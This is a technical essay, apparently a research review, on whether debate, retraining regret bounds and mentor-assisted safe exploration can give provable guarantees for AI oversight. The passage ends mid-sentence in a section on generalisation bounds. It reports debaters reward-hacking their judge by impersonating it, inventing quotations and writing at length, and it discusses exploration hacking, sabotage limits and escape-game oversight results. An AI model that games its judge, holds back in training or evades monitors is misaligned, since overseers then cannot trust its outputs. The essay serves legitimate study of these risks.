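Mathematics supports half of claim 2. A full tree of arguments and counterarguments, with a human verdict at the end of every branch, would be too large to run. But a theorem like the one for prover-estimator debate can show that debaters in equilibrium give nearly the same answers as the full tree would, as long as the arguments are stable. No theorem covers whether the tree's answers are true, which depends on the people judging it. Claim 3 depends on a regret bound for continual retraining, which assumes that the reward is right.

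Claim 4 rests on experts' analysis of possible attacks and some arithmetic. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most 0.1% of them are bad, it can take at most ten bad actions, so the developer must show that sabotage takes more than ten. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each of the ten. They also have a separately trained checker debate the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer resets the data centre after each run, because a hundred runs that could coordinate could include up to 1,000 bad actions.

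Claim 1 has the least support. It requires that an equilibrium with efficient debaters exists, which a proof could establish, and that training converges, which a flat reward curve would suggest. It also requires that the debaters converge to the equilibrium in the theorem, and Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for that. They don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

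### From an equilibrium to a trained model

The safety case cites one mathematical result in favour of convergence. Known algorithms can find the equilibrium of a tabular Stackelberg game in time proportional to the size of the game. A game is tabular if a table can list every strategy and its payoff. Buhl and colleagues call this result weak evidence because debate is not tabular. Debate has far too many strategies to list. If a critique has 150 words from a vocabulary of a thousand, there are $10^{450}$ possible critiques, and a full strategy must specify one for every argument the debater might face.

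Other results concern players who learn by playing repeatedly. If both use a suitable learning rule, the average of their play approaches an equilibrium. One standard rule guarantees that after $T$ debates, with $N$ strategies and rewards between 0 and 1, a player's average reward falls short of the best fixed strategy's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

The bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, so even $10^{450}$ strategies don't make it hopeless. But in the earlier example with five rounds and ρ = 4, the theorem for prover-estimator debate required training to be precise to 2.4 millionths of a point. By the formula, training reaches that precision after about $9 \times 10^{13}$ debates. This is an upper limit, and real training may need far fewer.

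The rule also has to store a weight for every strategy, which is impossible here. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* cites two papers that avoid this by giving the debaters a subroutine that searches the space of arguments for them, but this assumes much of what training is supposed to achieve. The guarantee also covers the average over the whole training run, while developers usually deploy the last model. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two learners can cycle through the three moves forever while the average frequency of each move approaches one third.

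Gradient descent can also stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the model increases its reward. A critic might need to learn both to find a subtle error and to explain it. If neither skill earns reward without the other, training may develop neither. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this possibility. They warn about bad constants or exponents because a model may know something from having seen many examples, and turning that knowledge into a step-by-step argument may take an enormous tree.

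*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs a tiny game in which learning fails even though honest play always wins. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, and a responder makes one of two replies. One argument is conclusive, so the judge reaches the right answer whatever the reply. If the proposer gives the other argument, the judge adopts the answer that the reply supports. The debaters don't know which argument is conclusive.

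Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, and the responder's reply supports that answer. The judge then rules for the proposer, so the proposer keeps its answer and argument and stays wrong in every later round. With a random start, this happens a quarter of the time.

A sensible responder would contradict the proposer. But training that optimises the responder's worst-case result does not favour this reply over any other, because in the worst case the proposer has the conclusive argument and every reply loses. If the reward excludes rounds that the responder could not have won, the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however long the game lasts. But this reward isn't always enough. In another example from the same paper, opposing debaters get half of all rounds wrong in the worst case, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

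Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium will be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would reinforce. This looks like convergence from the outside, because the reward levels off in both cases.

The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One idea is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely drops, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. The test is less convincing if the opponent is a copy of the same model, since the copy may hold back too. They expect to need new methods for inspecting a model's internals, and they call the missing guarantee a major gap.

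### Does a dominant strategy make training easier?

Prover-estimator debate is designed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, so when both players train at once, the estimator is always adapting to a slightly outdated version of the prover. In Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy. The opponent draws subclaims by a fixed calculation, so a developer could program that calculation and train only the proponent. Li and colleagues write that dominant strategies make training much more stable and tractable in practice, but their paper is theoretical and the claim still needs testing.

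The numbers partly support them. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a proponent may lose only one debate in 1,024 because it lied. To ensure that at most 5% of answers are false, training has to bring the proponent's reward within 0.05/1,024, or about 49 millionths, of the best possible. That margin is about 20 times as wide as the 2.4 millionths for prover-estimator debate, which reduces the number of debates in the formula above 400-fold, to about $2 \times 10^{11}$.

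But the incentive is still weak. If a developer stops training when the remaining possible gain is 0.1%, the theorem doesn't exclude a proponent that lies about everything.

### Debate experiments

Most early experiments asked people or models to debate without training them for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises this history. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got positive results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Another 2024 study, also led by Kenton, had more mixed results without that advantage. The second setting is closer to the theorems, which assume that debaters can compute more than the judge. In the first, debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, which is an easier advantage to exploit than extra computation.

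*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. Models of different strengths played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. In the debate game, the overseer was the judge. The researchers rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. In debate, stronger judges did better on three of the four question sets, while stronger debaters were hardly better at misleading them. On the fourth, strength made little difference to either side.

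Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the chance that every step succeeds was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. All four chances fall further as the overseen model gets stronger. These models were following prompts, so the result doesn't show what training could achieve.

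Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters from a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and another, Bob, wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

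Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with 77.3% from training directly on the right answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over training without Bob, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

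Debate training produced a more accurate solver but not an honest critic. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed, although letting Alice reply undid much of the damage.

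In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy also rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The experiment also gives some evidence about convergence. When the researchers matched Alice and Bob against versions from slightly earlier and later in training, both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycling. But they had not reached the best possible play. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained separately on the true answers, so it had abilities that debate had not drawn out. Training Bob to convince the judge of the truth was slow,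 perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

In a further test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, and it doesn't settle the question of exploration hacking. Training can reinforce right answers only if the model sometimes gives them, and a model that was hacking exploration would avoid giving them. The experiment also doesn't test the theorems about deep recursion, since the judge read the whole exchange and nobody broke claims into subclaims.

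### Judges who make mistakes

Even perfect debaters would need a reliable judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out over training and so worry mainly about systematic ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that a few wrong verdicts can do more damage than expected.

Suppose the best learner would make ten mistakes if the feedback were always right, but the feedback is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the feedback is supposed to be the correct answer, the known bound is about 142 mistakes if its hidden constants are one. A debater sees only the verdict on the debate it had. For cooperating debaters, the paper proves an upper limit of $16kd$ expected mistakes, where $k$ is the number of wrong verdicts and $d$ is the number of mistakes with a perfect judge. Here that limit is 16,000, which is more than the number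 of rounds, so it is vacuous. It falls below the number of rounds only when fewer than one verdict in 160 is wrong. A better proof could lower the factor of 16, but the paper also shows that for some problems the mistakes must grow in proportion to $k \cdot d$.

Experiments with people suggest that an error rate below one in 160 would be hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, much like the human oracle in the theorems. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

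Replacing people with models doesn't solve this, because weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate as people do (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Adding more model judges may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges tended to make the same mistakes.

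AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes building human error into the game. It assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but makes no assumption about which ones. The opponent may overwrite the human answers to any set of up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

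The assumption that people are rarely wrong depends on which questions are used to measure the error rate. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. The debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and they could steer towards an unusual kind that makes up less than 1% of normal questions. People could be wrong about every question of that kind without violating the assumption. A developer could instead measure the error rate on the questions that come up in debates, which are easy to record, but would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about whatever trained debaters choose to ask.

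Wei Dai, commenting on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answers. Dai also pointed out that everything relevant to a particular question may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so the opponent could overwrite all of it. A reply suggested checking some answers with larger teams of experts, or raising ε until debate stops making progress and then lowering it a little. Adjusting ε this way gives a usable setting, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

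The safety case needs people to judge AI research, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well they agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, on which estimated agreement is 77%. A mistake that all the researchers share would count as agreement, so their accuracy could be lower.

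Models did worse. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort, narrowly above chance, and 48% at its lowest. No other model was clearly better than guessing. Some models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used very little computation, so neither could form a considered opinion. Debate is also supposed to leave the judge with a much smaller question than whether a whole proposal is good, but this works only if the debaters can break the larger question down. Buhl and colleagues themselves worry that research taste may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument.

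*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared models' choices of experiments with what happened when another system tried to carry them out. Six models proposed 415 small experiments on language processing and ranked them in advance. Their top choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiment that the model auditors valued most, but not clearly more likely than whichever experiment the model had written first.

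### A theorem as one argument among several

Buhl and colleagues would combine the theorem with evidence from the model's behaviour and internals, hoping that the safety case holds even if each argument has flaws. If three independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are wrong.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the debate safety case, explains why such arguments are rarely independent. Research results share assumptions and methods, AI research agents share weights and training data, and human researchers share biases. If there is a 5% chance that a single flaw undermines all three arguments, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, about six times the estimate that assumes independence.

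Debate training and behavioural tests could easily share the same flaw. A model that holds back during training may also hold back during tests, and people who misjudge debates may misjudge test results in the same way. A model's behaviour can't affect whether a mathematical proof is valid, but the proof adds confidence only if its assumptions about training and judges are true. Much of the evidence for those assumptions would come from the same behavioural tests.

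The theorems are more useful as a guide to what to reward, because this doesn't depend on their constants. If lying wins even between ideal debaters, better training will only make debaters lie more skillfully, and theory can show this before anyone trains a model. In the two-argument game, for example, a reward that looks sensible gives the responder no reason to object. But a reward that works for ideal debaters may still fail in training. Kenton and colleagues used the reward that debate theory suggests, where one side gains what the other loses, and Bob still won almost every debate by being long-winded until they added a word limit. No theorem prescribes that limit. They tried 50, 100 and 150 words and note that a short critique may leave Bob unable to explain a subtle error.

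## When does a regret bound start to limit an agent's errors?

A debater that ends training at the right equilibrium can still go wrong later, when users give it tasks unlike those it trained on. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer therefore keeps retraining the model during deployment. The guarantee for this step comes from Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021).

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a long time. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. This assumes that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take resources away from people. Even in a low-stakes setting, a system can do harm through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

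### What retraining guarantees

The goal is to keep the total loss after $T$ decisions within $O(s \cdot k \cdot \sqrt{T})$ of an aligned system's, where $s$ is the largest loss one decision can cause and $k$ is the number of decisions between retrainings.

Such a bound comes from considering an aligned system that could take over from the real one at any point. If it takes over at the start, there is no loss. Each decision the real system makes before the handover adds its own loss. The total is therefore a sum of $T$ separate losses, each at most $s$, and online learning theory shows that gradient descent can keep such sums small.

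The proof has two conditions that real systems don't meet. First, training has to score every decision by its true long-term effect. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute this, and would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. A learned reward model with a low average error isn't enough, since an agent that optimises it can still have high regret. Second, the loss function has to be convex, so that gradient descent can't get stuck in a local optimum, and the loss functions of neural networks aren't. Christiano argues informally that if gradient descent misses the best model, it handicaps the aligned and the unaligned system alike. For neural networks, the bound is therefore an unproven target with a plausible argument behind it.

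Suppose the bound holds anyway, with a hidden constant of one. It then drops below the trivial ceiling of $sT$ only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which means the number of retrainings must exceed the number of decisions between them. Heavier use therefore makes the bound worse. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the developer retrains it every night, the bound is vacuous for the first 27 years. At a million decisions a day, it is vacuous for 2,700 years.

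Most of this delay comes from a loose formula. Treat each block of $k$ decisions as one large decision that can cost up to $s \cdot k$. There are $T/k$ blocks, so the standard bound for a system that retrains after every decision gives

$$s \cdot k \cdot \sqrt{T/k} = s\sqrt{kT}.$$

This bound is below $sT$ once $T$ exceeds $k$. In the example with 10,000 decisions a day, it limits the average loss to 10% of $s$ after 100 days. The derivation still requires convex losses and a perfect objective, but under the same conditions as before, the bound reduces the time needed from 27 years to a few months.

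A better formula does not reduce $s$, however. If one decision can cost a million dollars, then 10,000 decisions before the first retraining can cost ten billion. Christiano points out that the bound is meaningful only if $s \cdot k$ is small compared with everything at stake. The loss from a decision also includes its lasting effects, even if an aligned system makes all the later decisions. If one action can ruin everything permanently, $s$ is the entire value at stake, and the bound does not rule out losing all of it.

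### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Ordinary no-regret learning has the same weakness. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to a state with permanently high reward and the other to a state with permanently low reward, and it has no information about which is which.

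If Heaven gives one point per step and Hell gives none, an agent that guesses loses about 500 points on average over 1,000 steps and 500,000 over a million. Its average loss per step stays at half a point however long it runs. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent learns which action was right only when it is too late.

Most regret theorems avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always leave Hell. Others reset the agent to the start after each episode. A third approach compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no regret, because its actions there make no difference.

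These assumptions matter because the algorithms learn by trying everything. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an algorithm with a random exploration phase eventually enters every trap it encounters. Suppose one of the ten actions available in some state is fatal, and the agent picks an action at random 1% of the time. Random exploration then gives it a 0.1% chance of taking the fatal action on each visit to that state. The chance of a fatal action is 63% within 1,000 visits and over 99% within 5,000.

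An agent that can't safely try an action needs another source of information about it, such as a mentor. Asking the mentor every time would be safe but pointless. The theorems are therefore meant to show both that the agent does nearly as well as some reference policy and that it asks less and less often.

### A mentor and a list of possible worlds

Kosoy's agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor (Kosoy's term is "advisor") behaves. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it picks the best action with probability at least $p$.

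The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis and drops those that become too unlikely. At regular intervals it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor never would under at least one of them, the action could be a trap, and the agent lets the mentor act instead.

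The guarantee compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can end up much better than its mentor. Let $H$ be the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps the agent cares about, and $A$ the number of actions. The average regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below

$$C \left( \frac{N^6 \cdot \ln N \cdot (1/p + A) \cdot (\tau + 1)}{H} \right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\tau$ measures the cost of mistakes that the agent can recover from.

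In the most favourable case, $C = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. With two hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who picks the best action half the time, the bound starts to limit the agent's errors once the horizon exceeds 177 steps. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and $p = 0.1$, this takes 92 trillion steps, or 2.9 million years at one step per second. Reducing the bound from 100% to 10% takes 10,000 times as many steps.

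Much of that comes from requiring the bound to hold for every hypothesis. Kosoy first proves a bound on the regret averaged over the hypotheses, and this bound becomes informative after about 920,000 steps in the same example. A designer who accepts good performance in most of the possible worlds could therefore get a usable guarantee at a realistic scale if the constant $C$ is near one. But the horizon is proportional to $C^4$, so a constant of ten would again multiply it by 10,000.

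The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but $N$ can grow with it. Suppose each of 20 states has two actions, one of which is a trap. There are $2^{20}$ ways to place the traps, or about a million hypotheses, and the bound for every hypothesis becomes informative only at a horizon above $10^{37}$. Yet an agent that asked once in each state would know all the traps after 20 questions. The bound needs such a long horizon because the proof treats the hypotheses as an unstructured list.

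### A pessimist without a list

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the finite list with a set of world-models that can be infinite, such as every world a computer could simulate. The world never has to return to an earlier state. The only requirements are that the true world and the true mentor are among the possibilities and that rewards never fall to zero.

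At each step the agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until the rest hold at most a share $u$ of its total belief. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among the models it kept. The agent may hand over to the mentor if the mentor might do much better than this plan, and must hand over if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, this agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Neither result comes with a rate, so both could hold for an agent that asked for help at every step for the first trillion years. They would have preferred finite bounds, but the only finite performance bounds they know of for environments this general are bounds on prediction errors.

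Their safety theorem is different, because it does give a number. Choose any event that has never happened, for example some catastrophe that the designers never thought of. Among the agent's world-models is one that agrees with reality until the event happens and pays nothing afterwards. As long as the agent takes this model into account, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent avoids it or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

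$$\frac{u}{w},$$

where $w$ is the weight that the agent initially gives to this model. There is no hidden constant, and the bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. The designers don't have to describe the event or recognise it when it happens. They only have to trust that the mentor won't cause it.

The difficulty is that $w$ can be tiny. Suppose a model's initial weight halves with every bit needed to describe it, and specifying the catastrophe takes 100 bits. The model with the catastrophe then has at most $2^{-100}$ of the weight of the true one. Limiting the chance of catastrophe to 1% requires $u$ to be below $10^{-32}$, so the agent has to guard against almost every world-model that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

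Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the evidence raises the weight of the true model. This helps with the complexity of the world but not with the 100 bits, because the two models make identical predictions until the event happens, and the ratio between their weights stays the same until then. The designers can make the agent as safe as they like by lowering $u$, but the agent then asks the mentor more questions, and no theorem limits how many.

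The agent is also intractable to compute in general. It can avoid everything the mentor would never do and still behave differently from the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step, and heads yields twice the reward of tails, the agent learns to prefer heads, however pessimistic it is.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A practical agent needs a simpler test for when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base theirs on how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. They describe each situation by $n$ numbers and assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If the agent applies advice from a situation at distance $r$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most $L \cdot r$ lower than if it had asked again, where $L$ is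 a constant.

Their first theorem shows that this is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it. This holds even when each situation is a single number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows all the situations in advance.

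The proof cuts the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. Take a million sections, $L = 1$, and an agent that faces 100 million situations and asks 10,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the others. About half of its guesses are wrong, which makes nearly 50 million wrong choices. Each has on average a one in four million chance of catastrophe, which looks negligible. But the agent's chance of getting through all of them is about

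$$e^{-12.4} \approx 0.000004.$$

The agent would be safe if it asked once in every section, which would take a million questions, or 1% of the steps. The theorem holds because the sections can get finer as the agent runs longer, so any question budget that shrinks as a share of total steps is eventually too small.

To rule this out, Plaut, Zhu and Russell limit how complicated the mentor can be. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. In the example with a million sections, $d$ would be a million. They also assume that the situations don't cluster too tightly, with a parameter σ that is 1 in the easiest case and closer to 0 in harder ones. (A stricter limit on the policy class makes this second assumption unnecessary.)

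Their agent learns to predict the mentor from occasional random questions. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the harm from each mistake. Both the total added chance of catastrophe and the share of steps with a question go to zero as $T$ grows. But the share of steps with a question falls only as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is how many numbers describe a situation. With $n = 10$, halving that share takes $2^{42}$, or about four trillion, times as many steps.

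### The price of dimensions

Plaut and colleagues improved this rate in 2025 and extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare an agent and a mentor that start in the same state and then follow their own paths for $T$ steps, so an agent that enters Hell keeps losing points for as long as the mentor is in Heaven. The two guarantees are linked because a small chance of a harmful mistake limits the average loss. If the agent's total chance of leaving the mentor's path through a harmful mistake is 0.1, it loses at most about a tenth of the $T$ points on average.

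Their final theorem bounds the regret and the number of questions by

$$O\!\left(L \, T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} \left(d \log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} \left(d + \frac{1}{\sigma} + D^n\right)\right),$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets. It holds for infinitely many states, and the number of states doesn't appear. The number of dimensions, $n$, takes its place.

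Ignoring the logarithm, both quantities fall per step as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving them takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, which is about 4 million times as many at $n = 10$ and $5 \times 10^{30}$ at $n = 50$. This is a large improvement over 2024, when the factor at $n = 10$ was four trillion, but Plaut and colleagues call the result "only barely sublinear" for large $n$.

The agent has to collect advice from all over the space. Halving the range of each number divides the space into 1,024 regions if there are ten numbers, and about $10^{15}$ if there are fifty. To be safe, the agent needs regions much smaller than these.

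With the settings in the theorem, the algorithm asks at random with probability $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ at every step, however familiar the state is. The slow rate for questions is therefore a minimum for the mentor's workload as well as an upper limit, and no better proof could lower it. The numbers in the last column of the table could shrink with a better proof, because they show when the upper limit on regret first drops below $T$, with $L$, $d$, σ and the hidden constant all set to one.

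| Dimensions | Minimum share of steps with a question, for a million steps | Steps before this minimum falls to 10% | Steps before the regret bound says anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million | 40 million |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million | $3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{44}$ |
| 50 | 87% | $10^{102}$ | $10^{288}$ |

With one or two dimensions, the guarantee can limit the agent's errors at a scale a real system could reach. With ten, the mentor does more than half of the work over a million steps, and the theorem still doesn't rule out the agent losing every point.

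A developer could lower the rate of random questions, which an earlier theorem in the same paper allows to be set freely. But the bound on the agent's mistakes is inversely proportional to that rate, so halving the rate doubles the bound. The developer could prevent this by making the agent stricter about what counts as familiar, but the agent would then ask more questions again.

The reference policy also limits what a regret bound guarantees. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's errors. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to pursue an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. Needing such a mentor seriously restricts scalable oversight, since a person who can't tell whether an AI's research plan is sound may not know the safe next step either.

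### Low dimension and prior training

The description of a situation may contain thousands of numbers even when the situations that occur vary in only a few ways. For example, a camera image has millions of pixels, but if the camera only slides along a rail in front of a fixed scene, one number determines the whole image. The need for questions depends on how many small regions it takes to cover the states the agent visits. If those states vary in only two ways, a developer who knows this could use the settings for two dimensions, and the second row of the table would apply.

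This would make the bound useful only if the effective dimension were very small. Even reducing it from 1,000 to ten, which would be a great success in most of machine learning, would leave the developer in the fourth row.

The distances also have to be right. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that measured similarity by size would apply the wrong advice. To prevent this, the description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the description or the value of $L$, but it needs to measure the distance to the nearest earlier case without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Compressing the description to a few dimensions makes this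 harder, because it may discard the detail that separates a safe case from a fatal one.

Prior training is the more natural remedy, because no developer would deploy an agent that knows nothing. The agents that Plaut and colleagues study start without data and learn only by asking. The researchers expect that an initial data set would remove the need to cover the whole space with questions and could improve the bounds significantly, but they leave this to future work.

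*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that starts with a trained policy but has no mentor. At each step it either follows the policy or does nothing, which is always safe and earns zero. Following the policy earns at most one point but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from them.

The agent never acts on inputs beyond a certain distance. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until it has clear evidence that doing so is harmful there. It learns from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. For $n$ dimensions, the main term of the regret bound is of the order

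$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} \cdot (\ln T)^{n+1}.$$

The power of $T$ in this bound is better than with a mentor. At $n = 10$, halving its per-step value takes about 4,000 times as many steps, compared with 4 million times as many with a mentor. But the logarithms in the bound outweigh this improvement. An agent that never acts has a regret of at most $T$. With constants of one, the bound guarantees the trained agent a regret below $T$ only after 24 million steps in one dimension, and after about $10^{390}$ in ten.

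That number is so large mostly because Liaw and Plaut let the agent's permitted distance grow with $T$, since they assume no limit on how unusual the inputs can be. If all inputs were known to lie within a distance of one, nearly all the logarithms would disappear from the proof, and ten dimensions would take about $10^{20}$ steps. So the trained policy gives the agent a safe place to start, but under the theorem the agent still explores the surrounding space cell by cell. Liaw and Plaut mention that low intrinsic dimension might improve the rate, but they don't prove it.

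Prior training provably can't help if deployment is too different from it. When every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent can't find out whether its policy works there without risking a catastrophe. If it acts, it may lose everything, and if it never acts, it may miss a reward at every step, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks.

Experiments on narrower tasks have gone much better than these bounds suggest. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tests an algorithm called SOOPER on a real race car. The researchers first trained a policy on 25,000 recorded transitions, or roughly ten minutes of driving. SOOPER started from that policy and learned to drive nearly optimally, staying within its safety constraint throughout. Driving a race car involves much the same situations over and over, so ten minutes of data can cover most of them. An agent that takes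 on whatever research question its users send can't rely on this repetition.

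## Why are most learning-theory bounds vacuous for neural networks?

Neural networks usually perform much better than theory guarantees, as in the race car example. Learning theorists were studying this mismatch before anyone worked on AI oversight. Most of their bounds concern the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and on new data from the same source. These bounds were vacuous for large networks until 2017, when researchers began to find nonvacuous ones.

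### The description-length bound

Take one model that someone fixed before collecting any data, and test it on $m$ independent examples. Each example has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the model's true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than $t$ to at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ gives

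$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 4.8 percentage points.

A bound for a model chosen before seeing the examples doesn't cover training, because training uses the examples to pick the model. Suppose 1,000 models answer ten yes-or-no questions by guessing. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. A developer who keeps that model sees no errors in the training data, but the model will be wrong about half the time on new questions. A bound that covers training therefore has to hold for every model that training could have picked.

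The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is called the union bound. It lets the developer divide the failure probability among the models. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each possible model $h$ a share $P(h)$, with all the shares adding up to at most one, and allows that model a failure probability of $\delta \cdot P(h)$. A convenient choice is $P(h) = 2^{-C(h)}$, where $C(h)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe $h$. These shares add up to at most one as long as no description is the beginning of another. Putting $\delta \cdot 2^{-C(h)}$ in place of δ gives

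$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that this is easy to compute. A developer can train a model in any way, measure its training error and look up its file size. (An ordinary file doesn't mark its own end, but correcting for that adds only about $2\log_2 C(h)$ bits.)

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, has a description length of 280 billion bits. For a gap of 0.1, the developer needs

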